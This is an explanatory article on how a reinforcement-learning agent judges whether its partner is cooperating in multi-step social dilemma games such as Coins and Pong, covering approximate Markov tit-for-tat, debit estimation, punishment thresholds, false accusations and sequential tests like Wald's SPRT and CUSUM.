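# How an agent can tell whether its partner is cooperating in games played over many steps

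## Why is it hard to tell whether a partner is cooperating?

Conditional cooperation means cooperating with partners who cooperate and stopping with those who do not. For example, a conditional cooperator might lend tools only to neighbours who lend theirs. Biologists and economists study the practice because it lets self-interested individuals work together without leaving themselves open to exploitation, and computer scientists have tried to build it into artificial players. To follow this rule, a player (the agent) must first judge whether the other player (the partner) is cooperating. This takes no effort in the simplest games, but in games made up of many small steps the agent has to infer it.

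### Where the moves have labels

The simplest game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets 0. A player always scores more by defecting, whatever the partner does, yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

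When the same pair play repeatedly, each player can respond to the partner's earlier moves. The best-known strategy for this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025), tit-for-tat won both of the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Its reputation has since declined. In a later tournament with a format close to Axelrod's, it came fourteenth out of fifty.

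*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that a player with no memory can sustain only mutual defection in the repeated game, while one bit of memory is enough to play tit-for-tat and so to sustain cooperation. That bit records whether the partner's last move was cooperation or defection. The rules define which move is which, so a tit-for-tat player never has to work out whether a move was cooperative.

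### Coins, and what a single step means

Most joint activity isn't divided into rounds with named moves, so researchers usually model it as a Markov game. A Markov game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule giving the probability of each next state after the players' joint action, and a reward for each player at every step. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) uses a small Markov game called Coins as its test game.

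Two players, Red and Blue, move around a 5 by 5 board. At each step, both move up, down, left or right. Whenever there is no coin on the board, a red or blue one appears on a random square with probability 0.1. A player who walks onto a coin of either colour gains 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. A game lasts about 500 steps on average. The players' combined score is highest if each collects only its own colour, because taking the other player's coin lowers the total by 1.

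A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, "walk to red coins by the shortest route, otherwise wander" is a policy for Red. A *Q-value* is the expected total reward from taking a given action now and following given policies afterwards. Suppose Red is next to a blue coin, and both players will collect only their own colours from the next step on. Red's Q-value for taking the coin is then 1 point plus its expected reward from the rest of the game. An *advantage* is the Q-value of one action minus that of a reference action in the same state. Compared with stepping aside, taking the blue coin has an advantage of roughly 1 point for Red, while Blue loses 2 points and the chance to collect that coin.

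A *social dilemma* is a game in which each player gains by exploiting a cooperator, though all do better if all cooperate than if none do. Coins is an example. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained some players to maximise the sum of both scores and others to maximise only their own, then matched them. Two cooperative players averaged 68 points each, while two selfish players, who grabbed every coin, averaged 2. When a selfish player was matched with a cooperative one, the selfish player scored 109 and its partner scored −56. These scores have the same order as the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma.

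In Coins, however, a player earns these payoffs by following a whole policy, not by making any single move. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses "cooperate" and "defect" as labels for policies. It defines a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game that has cooperative and defecting policies whose long-run payoffs fall in the required order. (This order is a little looser than the one above, since it also admits games in which players defect only out of fear.) The definition is hard for an agent to apply to its partner, because the agent sees only some of the actions that the partner's policy produces.

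Suppose the only coin on the board is blue, two squares up and one square to the right of Red. Red has no coin of its own to collect, but it cannot stand still, because all four of its actions are moves. Two of them bring it closer to the blue coin. If Red means to steal the coin, it will choose one of those two. If it is moving at random until a red coin appears, it will choose one of them half the time. A step towards the coin is therefore only twice as likely when Red means to steal it as when Red is moving at random, and Red may have taken the coin by the time the evidence is overwhelming.

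Later versions of the game change this a good deal, and results from one version do not carry over to another. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) uses a 3 by 3 board with wrapped edges. Players may stay put, and a coin of each colour is always present. No square is more than two steps from any other, so a player's path is too short to infer much from. With two coins on the board, a single step can also bring Red closer to both its own coin and Blue's.

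### Five sources of ambiguity

**Actions aren't labeled as cooperation or defection.** Lerer and Peysakhovich tested a player, Grim, that labels them itself by counting any action as defection if it differs from the one its own cooperative policy prescribes. After the first defection, Grim permanently switches to grabbing every coin. Two Grim players averaged 2 points each, no better than two selfish players. An agent that instead estimated how much its partner had gained from an action (the *debit*) averaged 63 points when playing with a copy of itself.

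Grim also never forgives, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labelling. But Grim scored 109 against a purely cooperative player, exactly what a selfish player scores, so bad labels must have led it to start punishing its partner almost at once. The punishment then lasted because Grim never forgives.

**There may be several ways to cooperate.** In *Coordinate to cooperate or compete* (Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues, 2016), pairs of people played grid games in which each player earned 10 points for reaching a goal square and lost 1 point per attempted move. The round ended as soon as anyone reached a goal, so both could score only by arriving on the same turn. In one game the two players had to circle past each other. Clockwise and counterclockwise worked equally well, as long as both players chose the same direction. A partner who goes the other way blocks the path, which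 looks to the agent like obstruction even if both meant to help.

Another of their games had a harder version of the problem. One player had to walk around the other, and finished with 7 points while the one who waited got 9. The total is 16 whoever makes the detour, so a partner who stands and waits may be following a perfectly cooperative plan or may be insisting on the larger share. Lerer and Peysakhovich avoid this difficulty by assuming that cooperative policies are "exchangeable", meaning that any mixture of two cooperative plans is itself cooperative and that all cooperative plans split the reward in the same way. They note that where this assumption fails, the players have a coordination problem as well as a cooperation problem.

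**Consequences can come late.** The harm from a selfish act is immediate in Coins, where the victim loses its 2 points on the same step that the other player takes the coin. It comes later in Lerer and Peysakhovich's other test game, a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. Cooperative players learned to hit the ball gently back and forth. An aggressive shot does no damage until the ball has crossed the screen and passed the opponent's paddle. Delays can be much longer in games about shared resources. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes how a selfish act in these games benefits the player at once, while its effect on the group builds up over time. For example, someone who overfishes a lake has more to eat that day, but the neighbours don't notice the loss until the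 next season.

If an agent waits for damage to occur before judging its partner, its judgment is sound but too late to prevent it. To judge earlier, the agent must forecast the damage by making assumptions about what both players will do next, even though it does not yet know how its partner will behave.

**Actions and observations are noisy.** Even when each move is labelled as cooperation or defection, the label does not reveal the partner's intent if the move was an accident. *Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau, 2006) distinguishes mis-implementation, where the partner means to cooperate but actually defects by accident, from misperception, where the partner cooperates but the agent sees a defection. Au and Nau entered programs in a 2005 prisoner's dilemma competition in which each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. They calculated that a 200-round game had an 84% chance of containing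 errors in two consecutive rounds at least once, so an agent cannot assume that consecutive errors are rare.

Tit-for-tat does badly when players make mistakes. One accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players sets off a long run of retaliation, and over a long game any fixed error rate below one half lowers their average payoff to that of random play. With the payoffs above, that is 2.25 points a round instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

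A partner that means to cooperate may still defect by mistake. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, work out when an agent should attribute a defection to error in a single round. If a fraction ε of intended moves is reversed, an observed defection is more likely an accident than a choice only if the agent already believed, with probability above 1 − ε, that the partner meant to cooperate. This threshold is 90% at a 10% error rate, and it rises as errors become rarer.

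In the same study, an agent that tracks its partner's hidden intention did better against tit-for-tat than one that takes every executed move at face value. The gap closed only at 25% noise, the highest level tested. But when two copies of the intention-tracking agent played each other, their rate of mutual cooperation fell sharply between 10% and 15% noise, to 0.25, because each agent's suspicion increased the other's.

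In games played over many steps, an agent may not see its partner's moves. In experiments by Leibo and colleagues, each player saw only the part of the map around itself, so it could not see what its partner did elsewhere.

**A partner may withhold cooperation for a good reason.** Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, point out that a partner who refuses to help may be selfish, but may also be a conditional cooperator who believes the agent cheated first, or a generous partner who made a mistake. In Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich's conditional cooperator punishes a theft by switching for a while to the selfish policy and taking coins of every colour, so its movements during those steps are the same as a selfish player's.

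### An act, a degree or a type

"Is my partner cooperating?" can mean more than one thing, and the methods for answering it do not all have the same target.

A test may look for an uncooperative act, meaning an action that a cooperative partner would have avoided in the same state. Red's theft of a blue coin is an example. The agent can apply this test separately at every step.

A test may instead estimate a partner's *degree* of cooperation, which is a property of its policy and has to be measured over many actions. In an apple-gathering game, Leibo and colleagues counted how often each player fired a beam that could temporarily remove its rival from the game. They call a policy cooperative if such a measure falls below one threshold and defecting if it lies above another, so policies in between are neither. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's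 Dilemmas*, place policies on a scale from 0 for a defecting baseline to 1 for a cooperative one. They warn that the scale only ranks policies, so a partner at 0.6 is more cooperative than one at 0.3 but can't be called twice as cooperative. The degree may also change during a game, in which case an average over the whole history doesn't show how cooperative the partner is now.

The remaining thing to infer is the partner's intention or *type*, a hypothesis about what drives it, such as selfishness, altruism, or a readiness to cooperate with those who do the same. How much behaviour reveals about type depends on the game. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2016) observed that when both players reach their goals in a pure coordination game, they may have done so by luck alone, whereas in a social dilemma the same result is good evidence that both meant to cooperate.

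Judgments about these targets can easily differ. If Red steps onto one blue coin by accident, that act is uncooperative, but Red's degree of cooperation over the game is still high and its type is harmless. If Red is punishing Blue, it commits a series of uncooperative acts and its degree of cooperation is low for as long as the punishment lasts, even though Red isn't selfish.

The most troublesome case is a selfish partner that behaves cooperatively. Lerer and Peysakhovich fixed one player's policy in Coins and trained a selfish learner against it. A learner trained against their conditional cooperator learned to cooperate, while one trained against an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it. In the first pairing, a test of the partner's acts would have found little wrong and a test of its degree of cooperation would have given a high score, even though the partner was selfish throughout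 and behaved well because stealing coins did not increase its total reward.

Whether an agent needs to know what type of player its partner is, or only what the partner has done, depends on how it will use the judgment. If it only needs to make cheating unprofitable, it can judge the partner's acts alone. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent does this by setting the length of each punishment so that the partner loses more than it gained, without considering the partner's motive. An agent deciding whether to stop watching its coins needs to know the partner's type.

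## How can an action be compared with what a cooperative partner would have done?

In 2017, Lerer and Peysakhovich released a strategy called approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which compares a partner's single action with what a cooperative player would have done in its place. The agent estimates how much more the partner gained by doing something else. As in ordinary tit-for-tat, it starts by cooperating, retaliates if the partner cheats, and later goes back to cooperating. The strategy is "Markov" because it works in Markov games, and "approximate" because the agent uses neural networks that learn its policies and values imperfectly.

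The agent can practise the game without limit, but then plays a single game with a partner it has never played with before. It cannot study the partner's habits first, so it must learn during practice what cooperative play looks like.

### Training the two policies

The agent practises by self-play, in which a learning program controls both players. The program learns cooperative policies when each player's reward is the sum of both scores, and selfish ones when it is the player's own score. Only the reward differs, so any algorithm that learns a game well through self-play will work. *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that in their modified Pong the program learned directly from the pixels on the screen, over 38,000 games.

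Self-play produces a policy for each of the two players. If the agent is Blue in Coins, it plays Blue's cooperative policy and keeps Red's as its cooperative reference policy, which is its best guess at what a cooperative Red would do in any state. It uses Blue's selfish policy to punish Red.

### Putting a price on one action

At each step, the agent sees the state *s* and the action *a*₂ that the partner took. It then computes the debit:

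D = Q₂ᶜᶜ(*s*, *a*₂) − Q₂ᶜᶜ(*s*, π₂ᶜ(*s*))

Here π₂ᶜ(*s*) is the action that the cooperative reference policy prescribes for the partner in state *s*. Q₂ᶜᶜ is the partner's Q-value when both players follow their cooperative policies from the next step on. The debit is therefore the advantage to the partner of the action it took over the cooperative action.

The calculation assumes that both players cooperate after the action, so the debit measures the effect of that action alone. For example, when Red steps towards a blue coin, the agent calculates what would happen if Red then cooperated and left the coin alone. In that case the step gains Red nothing, so the debit is about zero. Red incurs a debit only on landing on the coin, so the agent doesn't have to guess where Red is heading, but it also gets no warning of the theft.

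When the partner in Pong hits an aggressive shot, the agent works out how the rally would continue under cooperative play. If the agent's own cooperative policy would fail to reach the ball, the shot has already raised the partner's expected reward, so the agent records the debit as soon as the ball leaves the partner's paddle, before the point is lost.

To get the Q-values, the agent could train another neural network to predict them, but Peysakhovich and Lerer note that such a network can be hard to train. The alternative is to estimate the debit from rollouts, which are simulated continuations of the game:

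1. If the partner's action is the one that the reference policy prescribes, the debit is zero and the agent simulates nothing.
2. If the actions differ, the agent makes B copies of the current state. In each copy the partner takes its actual action, and then both players follow their cooperative policies for a set number of steps.
3. The agent makes another B copies in which the partner takes the prescribed action instead, and continues them in the same way.
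4. The debit is the partner's average total reward after the actual action minus its average after the prescribed one.

This takes a lot of computation, since every mismatched move requires simulating 2B games. It also requires a working model of the game. *Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Jacq, Perolat and colleagues, 2019) points out that Lerer and Peysakhovich's approach needs access to the game's dynamics and a training stage before play, so it does not suit an agent that has to learn the game while playing it.

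### One stolen coin

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the tournament scores. Blue is the agent and Red is its partner. The only coin on the board is blue and lies just to Red's right. Under the reference policy, Red would step left. Instead, Red steps right and takes the coin.

The two actions differ, so the agent simulates 100 games from each. Red averages 6.1 points in the games that start with the theft and 5.0 in the games that start with the step left, so the debit is 1.1. The stolen coin accounts for one point, and the other 0.1 comes from timing. Blue would have needed a few steps to reach the coin, so when Red takes it at once, the next coin, which may be red, can appear a little sooner.

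The agent adds the debit to a running balance, W, which starts at zero. It then compares W with a threshold, T, which leaves some room for errors in the estimates. If T is 2 and the balance is 1.1, Blue keeps collecting only blue coins. If Red steals again, for another 1.1, the balance rises to 2.2, which is over the threshold, so Blue switches to its selfish policy for *k* steps.

To choose *k*, the agent simulates how much the partner would lose if both players were selfish for a while before returning to cooperation. The Coins scores allow a rough estimate. Over about 500 steps, a player earns 66 points less from mutual grabbing than from mutual cooperation, so Red loses about 0.13 points per step of grabbing, and it takes 17 steps to cancel a gain of 2.2. Because that would only bring Red back to where it started, the strategy has a second setting, α, that makes Red lose more than it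 gained. For Red to lose twice its gain, Blue has to grab coins for 34 steps. Blue then goes back to cooperating, with a balance of zero.

Jacq and colleagues do the same arithmetic for players who meet in many separate games and punish for whole games at a time. Let V_d be what a player earns in a game by defecting against cooperators, V_c what it earns by cooperating, and V_r what it earns while the others retaliate. The number of games of retaliation needed is then

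K = (V_d − V_c) / (V_c − V_r), rounded up.

With scores of 109, 68 and 2 from Coins, where 2 is the score of two selfish players, this is 41/66, so one game of retaliation is enough to cancel the gain from a whole game of theft. In the experiments, retaliating for one game more than the formula requires made the players noticeably more robust against selfish learners. Jacq and colleagues retaliate more harshly, by holding the defector's reward as low as they can.

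Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that if an agent follows an exact version of their strategy, a self-interested partner does best by cooperating whenever the agent is cooperating. The proof assumes that the agent's policies and Q-values are free of errors and that cooperative policies are exchangeable. It also assumes that the partner can't escape the punishment by departing from its own selfish policy, and that the partner cares enough about later rewards for the punishment to outweigh the gain from defecting.

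### Different routes to the same result

A cooperative partner will not always make the move that the agent's reference policy prescribes. Suppose the only coin is red and lies two squares up and one square to the right of Red. Red can reach it in three steps by moving up twice and right once, in any order. If the reference policy starts with up and Red starts with right, the actions don't match, but Red collects the coin on the third step either way and the game continues from the same position. The simulated totals differ only by chance, so the expected debit is zero.

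The same holds for any partner whose policy is different from the reference policy but equivalent in outcome, meaning that it gives the partner the same expected reward from every state. The argument has three steps:

1. Let the partner take one action from its own policy. This gives it some reward and leads to a new state.
2. From the new state, its own policy and the reference policy are worth the same to it. So taking one action from its own policy and then switching to the reference policy is worth as much as following its own policy throughout.
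3. Following its own policy throughout is worth as much as following the reference policy throughout. The two terms of the debit are therefore equal on average, and their difference is zero.

An agent that matches actions, like Lerer and Peysakhovich's Grim, has no such protection. When there is no coin on the board, it makes little difference where Red goes, so two perfectly cooperative players may well move in different directions. Suppose the partner and the reference policy each pick one of the four moves at random. They agree on one step in four, and the chance that they agree three times in a row is 1 in 64. Grim would almost certainly begin its permanent punishment within three steps, before its partner had a chance to steal anything.

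Checking whether a partner's action matches the cooperative one can work if the players have agreed on a plan beforehand. The algorithm of Jacq and colleagues punishes any departure from the joint cooperative strategy, except during steps set aside for exploration. It can be this strict because its players learn the same strategy, see one another's rewards and tell one another when they are exploring. In tests on small matrix games and grid games, two ordinary selfish learning algorithms never scored higher against it than it scored against itself. But in Lerer and Peysakhovich's setting, the agent's partner is a stranger and they have agreed on nothing, so the agent has to allow for other ways of cooperating.

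The debit also treats a clumsy partner mildly. If Red takes a roundabout path to its own coin, it earns less than the reference policy would have earned it, so the debit is zero or negative. (An agent that counted its own losses instead would judge some of these cases differently.)

### The tournament

Lerer and Peysakhovich compared the strategies in a tournament with 1,000 games for every pairing, in both Coins and their modified Pong. In Coins, two players using approximate Markov tit-for-tat scored 63 each, keeping 61 of the 66 points that separate mutual cooperation from mutual selfishness, while two Grim players kept none. False accusations probably account for most of the other 5 points, because neither tit-for-tat player sets out to steal.

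Against selfish players, approximate Markov tit-for-tat averaged −14 points, while a pure cooperator averaged −56. This is much better protection, but it is incomplete, since a player who is selfish from the start gets 2 in the same position. Some of this loss is unavoidable for a strategy that forgives, because the partner can steal until its balance passes the threshold, and can do so again each time a punishment ends.

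Peysakhovich and Lerer's follow-up paper compares strategies for Pong, using the 18 pairs of players they trained for the original study. They score each strategy on three measures. *Self-match* is its average score when it plays a copy of itself. *Safety* is its score against a selfish player minus the score selfish players get against each other, so a strategy that can't be exploited scores about 0. *Incentive* is how much more a partner earns by cooperating with the strategy than by being selfish towards it.

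The comparison includes a rival strategy, the consequentialist conditional cooperator, which tracks its own total reward instead of the partner's actions. It acts selfishly whenever this total falls below a threshold calculated from simulated games.

| Strategy in Pong | Self-match | Safety | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperator | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| Selfish | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
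| Consequentialist conditional cooperator | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |

Only the two conditional strategies give the partner a higher score for cooperating. A partner loses 12.3 points by cooperating with a pure cooperator, but gains 2.6 by cooperating with approximate Markov tit-for-tat. The other conditional strategy does slightly better on all three measures and takes less computation. In ordinary Pong, then, estimating the value of each of the partner's actions had no advantage over tracking one's own score. The researchers also tested the other strategy in Coins, on a larger 8 by 8 board, where it was just as effective.

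### When losses are rare and large

An agent that watches only its own score can't detect a partner's aggression until it loses points, and Peysakhovich and Lerer modified Pong to delay those losses. In their "risky Pong", a player who concedes a point usually loses nothing, but one time in ten loses 20 points. The average loss is still 2 points, so aggression is as harmful as before, but in a game of 1,000 steps the victim may not notice it for a long time.

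| Strategy in risky Pong | Self-match | Safety | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperator | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Selfish | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |
| Consequentialist conditional cooperator | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |

Here selfish players could exploit the consequentialist strategy, and its partners now earned more by cheating than by cooperating. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat still resisted exploitation and gave its partners a reason to cooperate, because the debit depends on an action's expected consequences rather than on whether the loss actually occurs.

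The researchers present this as a case where judging actions works better than judging results, and on safety and incentive it does. But approximate Markov tit-for-tat does poorly against itself. Two players using it averaged −3.6, closer to the −5.8 of two selfish players than to the −0.7 of two cooperators, so they must have spent much of the game punishing each other. Noisy debits are the likely cause, because rare losses of 20 points make the simulated totals vary a great deal, and Peysakhovich and Lerer mention that the rollouts need large batches in this game.

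### Partners with another idea of fairness

The argument about different routes covers only policies that give the partner the same reward, so it leaves out a partner that wants to cooperate but would divide the gains differently. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested this case in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, using a modified version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Their agents can define cooperation by standards other than the sum of the rewards, and they punish by minimising the partner's reward instead of playing selfishly. To reduce noise, they also compute the debit from the immediate rewards of the two actions, without rollouts. This works well enough in Coins, where stealing a coin brings a reward immediately, but it would miss an aggressive shot in Pong, where the reward comes later.

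Agents trained separately usually cooperated when they met in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in Coins, which each have one obvious way to cooperate. Stastny and colleagues then designed an asymmetric version of Coins that has more than one. A "cooperation coin" gives a reward only if both players step on it together, and it rewards one of them more than the other. A "disagreement coin" rewards only the player of its own colour, who can take it alone. The players earn the highest total reward by always going for the cooperation coin. Under a standard that also penalises inequality, the worse-off player can take a disagreement coin now and then.

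Each pairing received a score from 0, for a breakdown of cooperation, to 1, for the best possible result by either standard. Two agents that maximised the total scored 0.82, and two that penalised inequality scored 0.95. A pair with one agent of each kind scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 with the roles reversed.

The way the debit works suggests why the roles matter so much. If the worse-off player penalises inequality, it will sometimes take a disagreement coin. Its partner, who expects both of them to always go for the cooperation coin, sees an unauthorised gain and punishes it. If the worse-off player instead maximises the total, it passes up coins its partner would have let it take. It gains nothing by this, so it runs up no debit and neither player has a reason to punish. Stastny and colleagues confirm that their agents treated some actions as defection even though the partner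 was following its own fair standard.

Their remedy is to give the agent a list of acceptable standards. Before punishing, the agent checks whether the partner is simply following a different standard, and if so it picks again from its list. In the arrangement that had scored 0.12, replacing the inequality-averse player with one that accepted both standards raised the score to 0.69. The drawback for the flexible agent is that a partner that insists on its preferred standard will always get its way.

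### A later version that needs less information

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat requires the agent to know the partner's rewards and to train policies for both players in advance. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires neither. The agent compares the partner's actions with what its own cooperative policy would have done in the partner's position. At each step, it works out how much the partner's action is worth to itself, subtracts this from the average worth of the actions that policy might have taken, and adds the difference to a running total that can't fall below zero. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total to zero. This total measures the agent's loss, whereas the debit in approximate Markov tit-for-tat measures the partner's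 gain. The results are therefore evidence about the general approach of keeping a balance and punishing when it gets too high, but only indirectly about the debit.

In the experiments, the partner was a selfish learner trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives the pair 6 points a round, two such learners ended up with a total of 2. An agent that always cooperated averaged only 0.7 points against the learner's 3.7. When the agent used the switching rule, it and the learner together reached 5.99 points, even when the agent was still learning its own policies during play. The rule also brought the pair close to the maximum in a repeated stag hunt, a game in which players must coordinate on the better of two stable outcomes.

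But each round of these games is a single choice, so the agent faces little of the ambiguity the comparison is meant to resolve. The harder test was CleanUp-Lite, a game on a 4 by 5 grid. Players earn a point for each apple they pick, but apples grow well only if someone cleans a river, which earns nothing. A player can also zap the other, putting it out of action for five rounds.

Two selfish learners earned 14 points between them in this game. A selfish learner and an agent that always cooperated earned 18, while a selfish learner and an agent with the switching rule earned 16. The results varied by 2 to 5 points, so these differences are uncertain, but they don't suggest that punishment helped. The switching agent got its partner to clean somewhat more, but it also tried to zap its partner about twice as often as the agent that always cooperated, and a zapped player can't clean the river.

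## How do estimation errors turn into false accusations?

An agent that uses approximate Markov tit-for-tat checks at every step whether the balance of debits has passed the threshold T. Each debit is an estimate, so the balance contains the agent's own errors as well as the partner's real gains. If the errors are large enough, the agent punishes a partner who has done nothing wrong.

The Coins tournament gives an idea of how often false punishment happened. Lerer and Peysakhovich report that a pure cooperator averaged 68 points with another pure cooperator, but only 65 with an approximate Markov tit-for-tat player, who scored 69. A pure cooperator doesn't steal, so false punishment probably explains the missing 3 points. A player who grabs coins for a whole game lowers a cooperator's score by 124 points and raises its own by 41. Grabbing for 2.4% of the game would lower the cooperator's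 score by about 3 points and raise the grabber's by about 1, which matches the reported scores.

The damage was greater when two tit-for-tat players met. If each had wrongly punished the other for 2.4% of the game and nothing else had gone wrong, each would have lost 3 points, gained 1 and finished with 66. They averaged 63, probably because a false accusation leads to real thefts. While Blue punishes Red, it takes Red's coins, which may push Red's own balance over the threshold. If Red is still retaliating when Blue resumes cooperating, Blue starts counting real thefts against Red.

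### Errors that add up and errors that cancel

Suppose the agent's debits are too high by an average of 0.01 per step. Over a 500-step game, this *bias* adds 5 points to the balance, about as much as five stolen coins. If the threshold T is 2, the balance passes it around step 200 even if Red has never taken a blue coin. The agent then punishes Red and resets the balance to zero, and the same error starts to build up again.

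Random errors make some estimates too high and others too low, so they partly cancel when added up. Their total typically grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 500 steps, random errors of about 0.01 per step add up to about 0.22 (0.01 × √500), whereas a bias of 0.01 per step adds up to 5.

The agent can also reduce random error by simulating more games. If the partner's total in one simulated game has a standard deviation of *s*, then a debit based on B games for each action has a standard deviation of *s*√(2/B). If *s* is 1 point and B is 400, the standard deviation is 0.07 points for each debit and about 1.6 points for the balance after 500 steps. Simulating four times as many games halves both figures but does not reduce bias.

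Rollouts also have some bias, because the agent has to cut them off at some point. In Pong, a rollout that ends before the ball reaches the other side gives an aggressive shot a debit of zero. This bias makes the agent miss defections. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that rollouts only need to run as long as an action can still affect rewards.

Estimation errors affect the agent's judgment only when its partner's action differs from the one the reference policy prescribes. The agent is therefore more likely to wrongly punish a cooperative partner with unfamiliar habits than one that plays much as the agent would.

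### Actions that cooperative players never take

A neural network trained to predict Q-values would be much faster than rollouts, because each mismatched action would need only two predictions instead of the 800 simulated games needed when B is 400. Lerer and Peysakhovich explain in their appendix why such a network is hard to train.

One cause is bias in the network, which accumulates over the game. A trained network makes the same error whenever a position recurs, whereas each rollout has new random errors. If the network overestimates the value of a harmless move, the agent counts that move against the partner each time.

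The other reason is that the network must be accurate for actions that cooperative players never take. Standard training gives good estimates only for the states that the players visit. Cooperative players in Coins never collect each other's coins, so this training includes no examples of theft, the action whose value the agent most needs to estimate correctly. The network's estimate for theft is therefore a guess.

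Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore added a second stage of training, in which they kept the cooperative policies fixed. One player followed a mixture of cooperative, selfish and random behaviour while its partner cooperated. After each action, the program moved its estimate towards the reward received plus the estimated value of cooperative play from the next state. This let the network learn the value of a theft followed by cooperation from both players, which is needed to calculate the debit. Its estimates became accurate enough to maintain cooperation in Coins, but rollouts still worked better. The Coins board has only 25 squares, and in a larger game a mixture of policies would leave many more situations unvisited.

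### Choosing the threshold

Raising T protects honest partners but lets thieves steal more before they are accused. The table shows the trade-off for a 500-step game in which each debit has a random error of 0.07 and each theft adds 1.1. The percentages are approximate and assume no bias. The last column shows the effect of a bias of 0.01 with no random error.

| T | Chance of punishing an honest partner | Coins a thief takes before the first punishment | Step at which bias alone reaches T |
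|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 20% | 2 | 200 |
| 3 | 5% | 3 | 300 |
| 4 | 1% | 4 | 400 |

A higher threshold works well against random error but only delays the effect of bias. It also lets the partner gain up to T without punishment, which a calculating partner could exploit. The setting α makes the partner lose more than it gained. A higher α deters theft better but makes each false accusation more harmful. Because the punishment is proportional to the balance, raising T makes false accusations rarer but the resulting punishments longer. With α at 2, a wrongly punished partner loses about 4 points if T is 2, and about 8 if T is 4.

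The percentages would be lower if the agent checked the balance only once, at the end of the game. With T at 2, an honest partner would have a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold. Checking at every step doubles the risk, because the balance may pass T and later fall back below it. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) compares reapplying a one-off test to a growing record with p-hacking, the practice of reanalysing data until a result looks significant.

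If the game never ended, random error alone would eventually carry the balance past any fixed T. *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses* (Rubinstein, 1979) studies a similar problem in law. A tax authority finds undeclared income but can't tell whether the taxpayer hid it or forgot it. The authority knows how often honest people forget, and punishes an offence only if the taxpayer's past rate of offending exceeds the honest rate by some margin.

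With no margin, the authority punishes even an honest taxpayer infinitely often. With a constant margin of 2 percentage points, a taxpayer can cheat on an extra 1% of occasions forever and face only a finite number of punishments. Rubinstein proves that the authority can avoid both problems if the margin shrinks towards zero slowly enough. If honest people forget 10% of the time, the smallest workable margin tolerates about 63 offences in 500 periods, where 50 are expected, and about 544 in 5,000, where 500 are expected. The tolerated excess therefore grows from 13 offences to 44, even though the tolerated rate falls. A fixed T doesn't allow for that growth. Rubinstein's authority also has an advantage over the agent, because it knows the accident rate, while the agent doesn't know its own bias.

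An agent might instead learn during play how large its test score normally gets. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht, 2019) presents such a test, which checks whether another player is following a hypothesised behaviour. The test is guaranteed to be correct only asymptotically, as the number of observations grows without limit, so it offers less assurance in a single short game.

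### Two standard tests

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the sequential probability ratio test, which decides between two hypotheses while the data are still coming in. The hypotheses might be "Red is following the selfish policy" and "Red is following the cooperative policy". After each action, the observer divides the action's probability under the selfish policy by its probability under the cooperative policy and adds the logarithm of the result to a running total. The observer accepts the selfish hypothesis if the total reaches an upper threshold and the cooperative one if it reaches a lower threshold. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain that no test with the same limits on its error rates needs fewer observations on average, provided the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution.

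For example, if a thief is twice as likely as a randomly moving player to step towards a blue coin, each such step adds log 2, or 0.69, to the log-likelihood ratio. An upper threshold of log 100, or 4.6, keeps the chance of a false accusation to at most 1%. The observer then needs seven such steps in a row to accuse Red, by which time Red could have reached almost any coin on the board.

Wald's thresholds follow directly from the error rates the observer will accept. T, by contrast, is a number of points, so the agent has to find out by trial how often honest partners exceed it. But Wald's test also requires a probability for every action under cooperative play, so a partner who cooperates in a different way may look guilty, much as it does to Grim. The debit avoids this problem.

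Wald's test also stops once it reaches a verdict, and a partner may start stealing after that. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, keeps watching for a change. If ℓₙ is the logarithm of the ratio for observation *n*, the running total is

Wₙ = max(Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ, 0)

and the observer raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky show, this is equivalent to starting a new one-sided Wald test at every step and raising the alarm when any of them reaches the threshold. A long record of good behaviour can't hide a later change, because some of those tests began after it.

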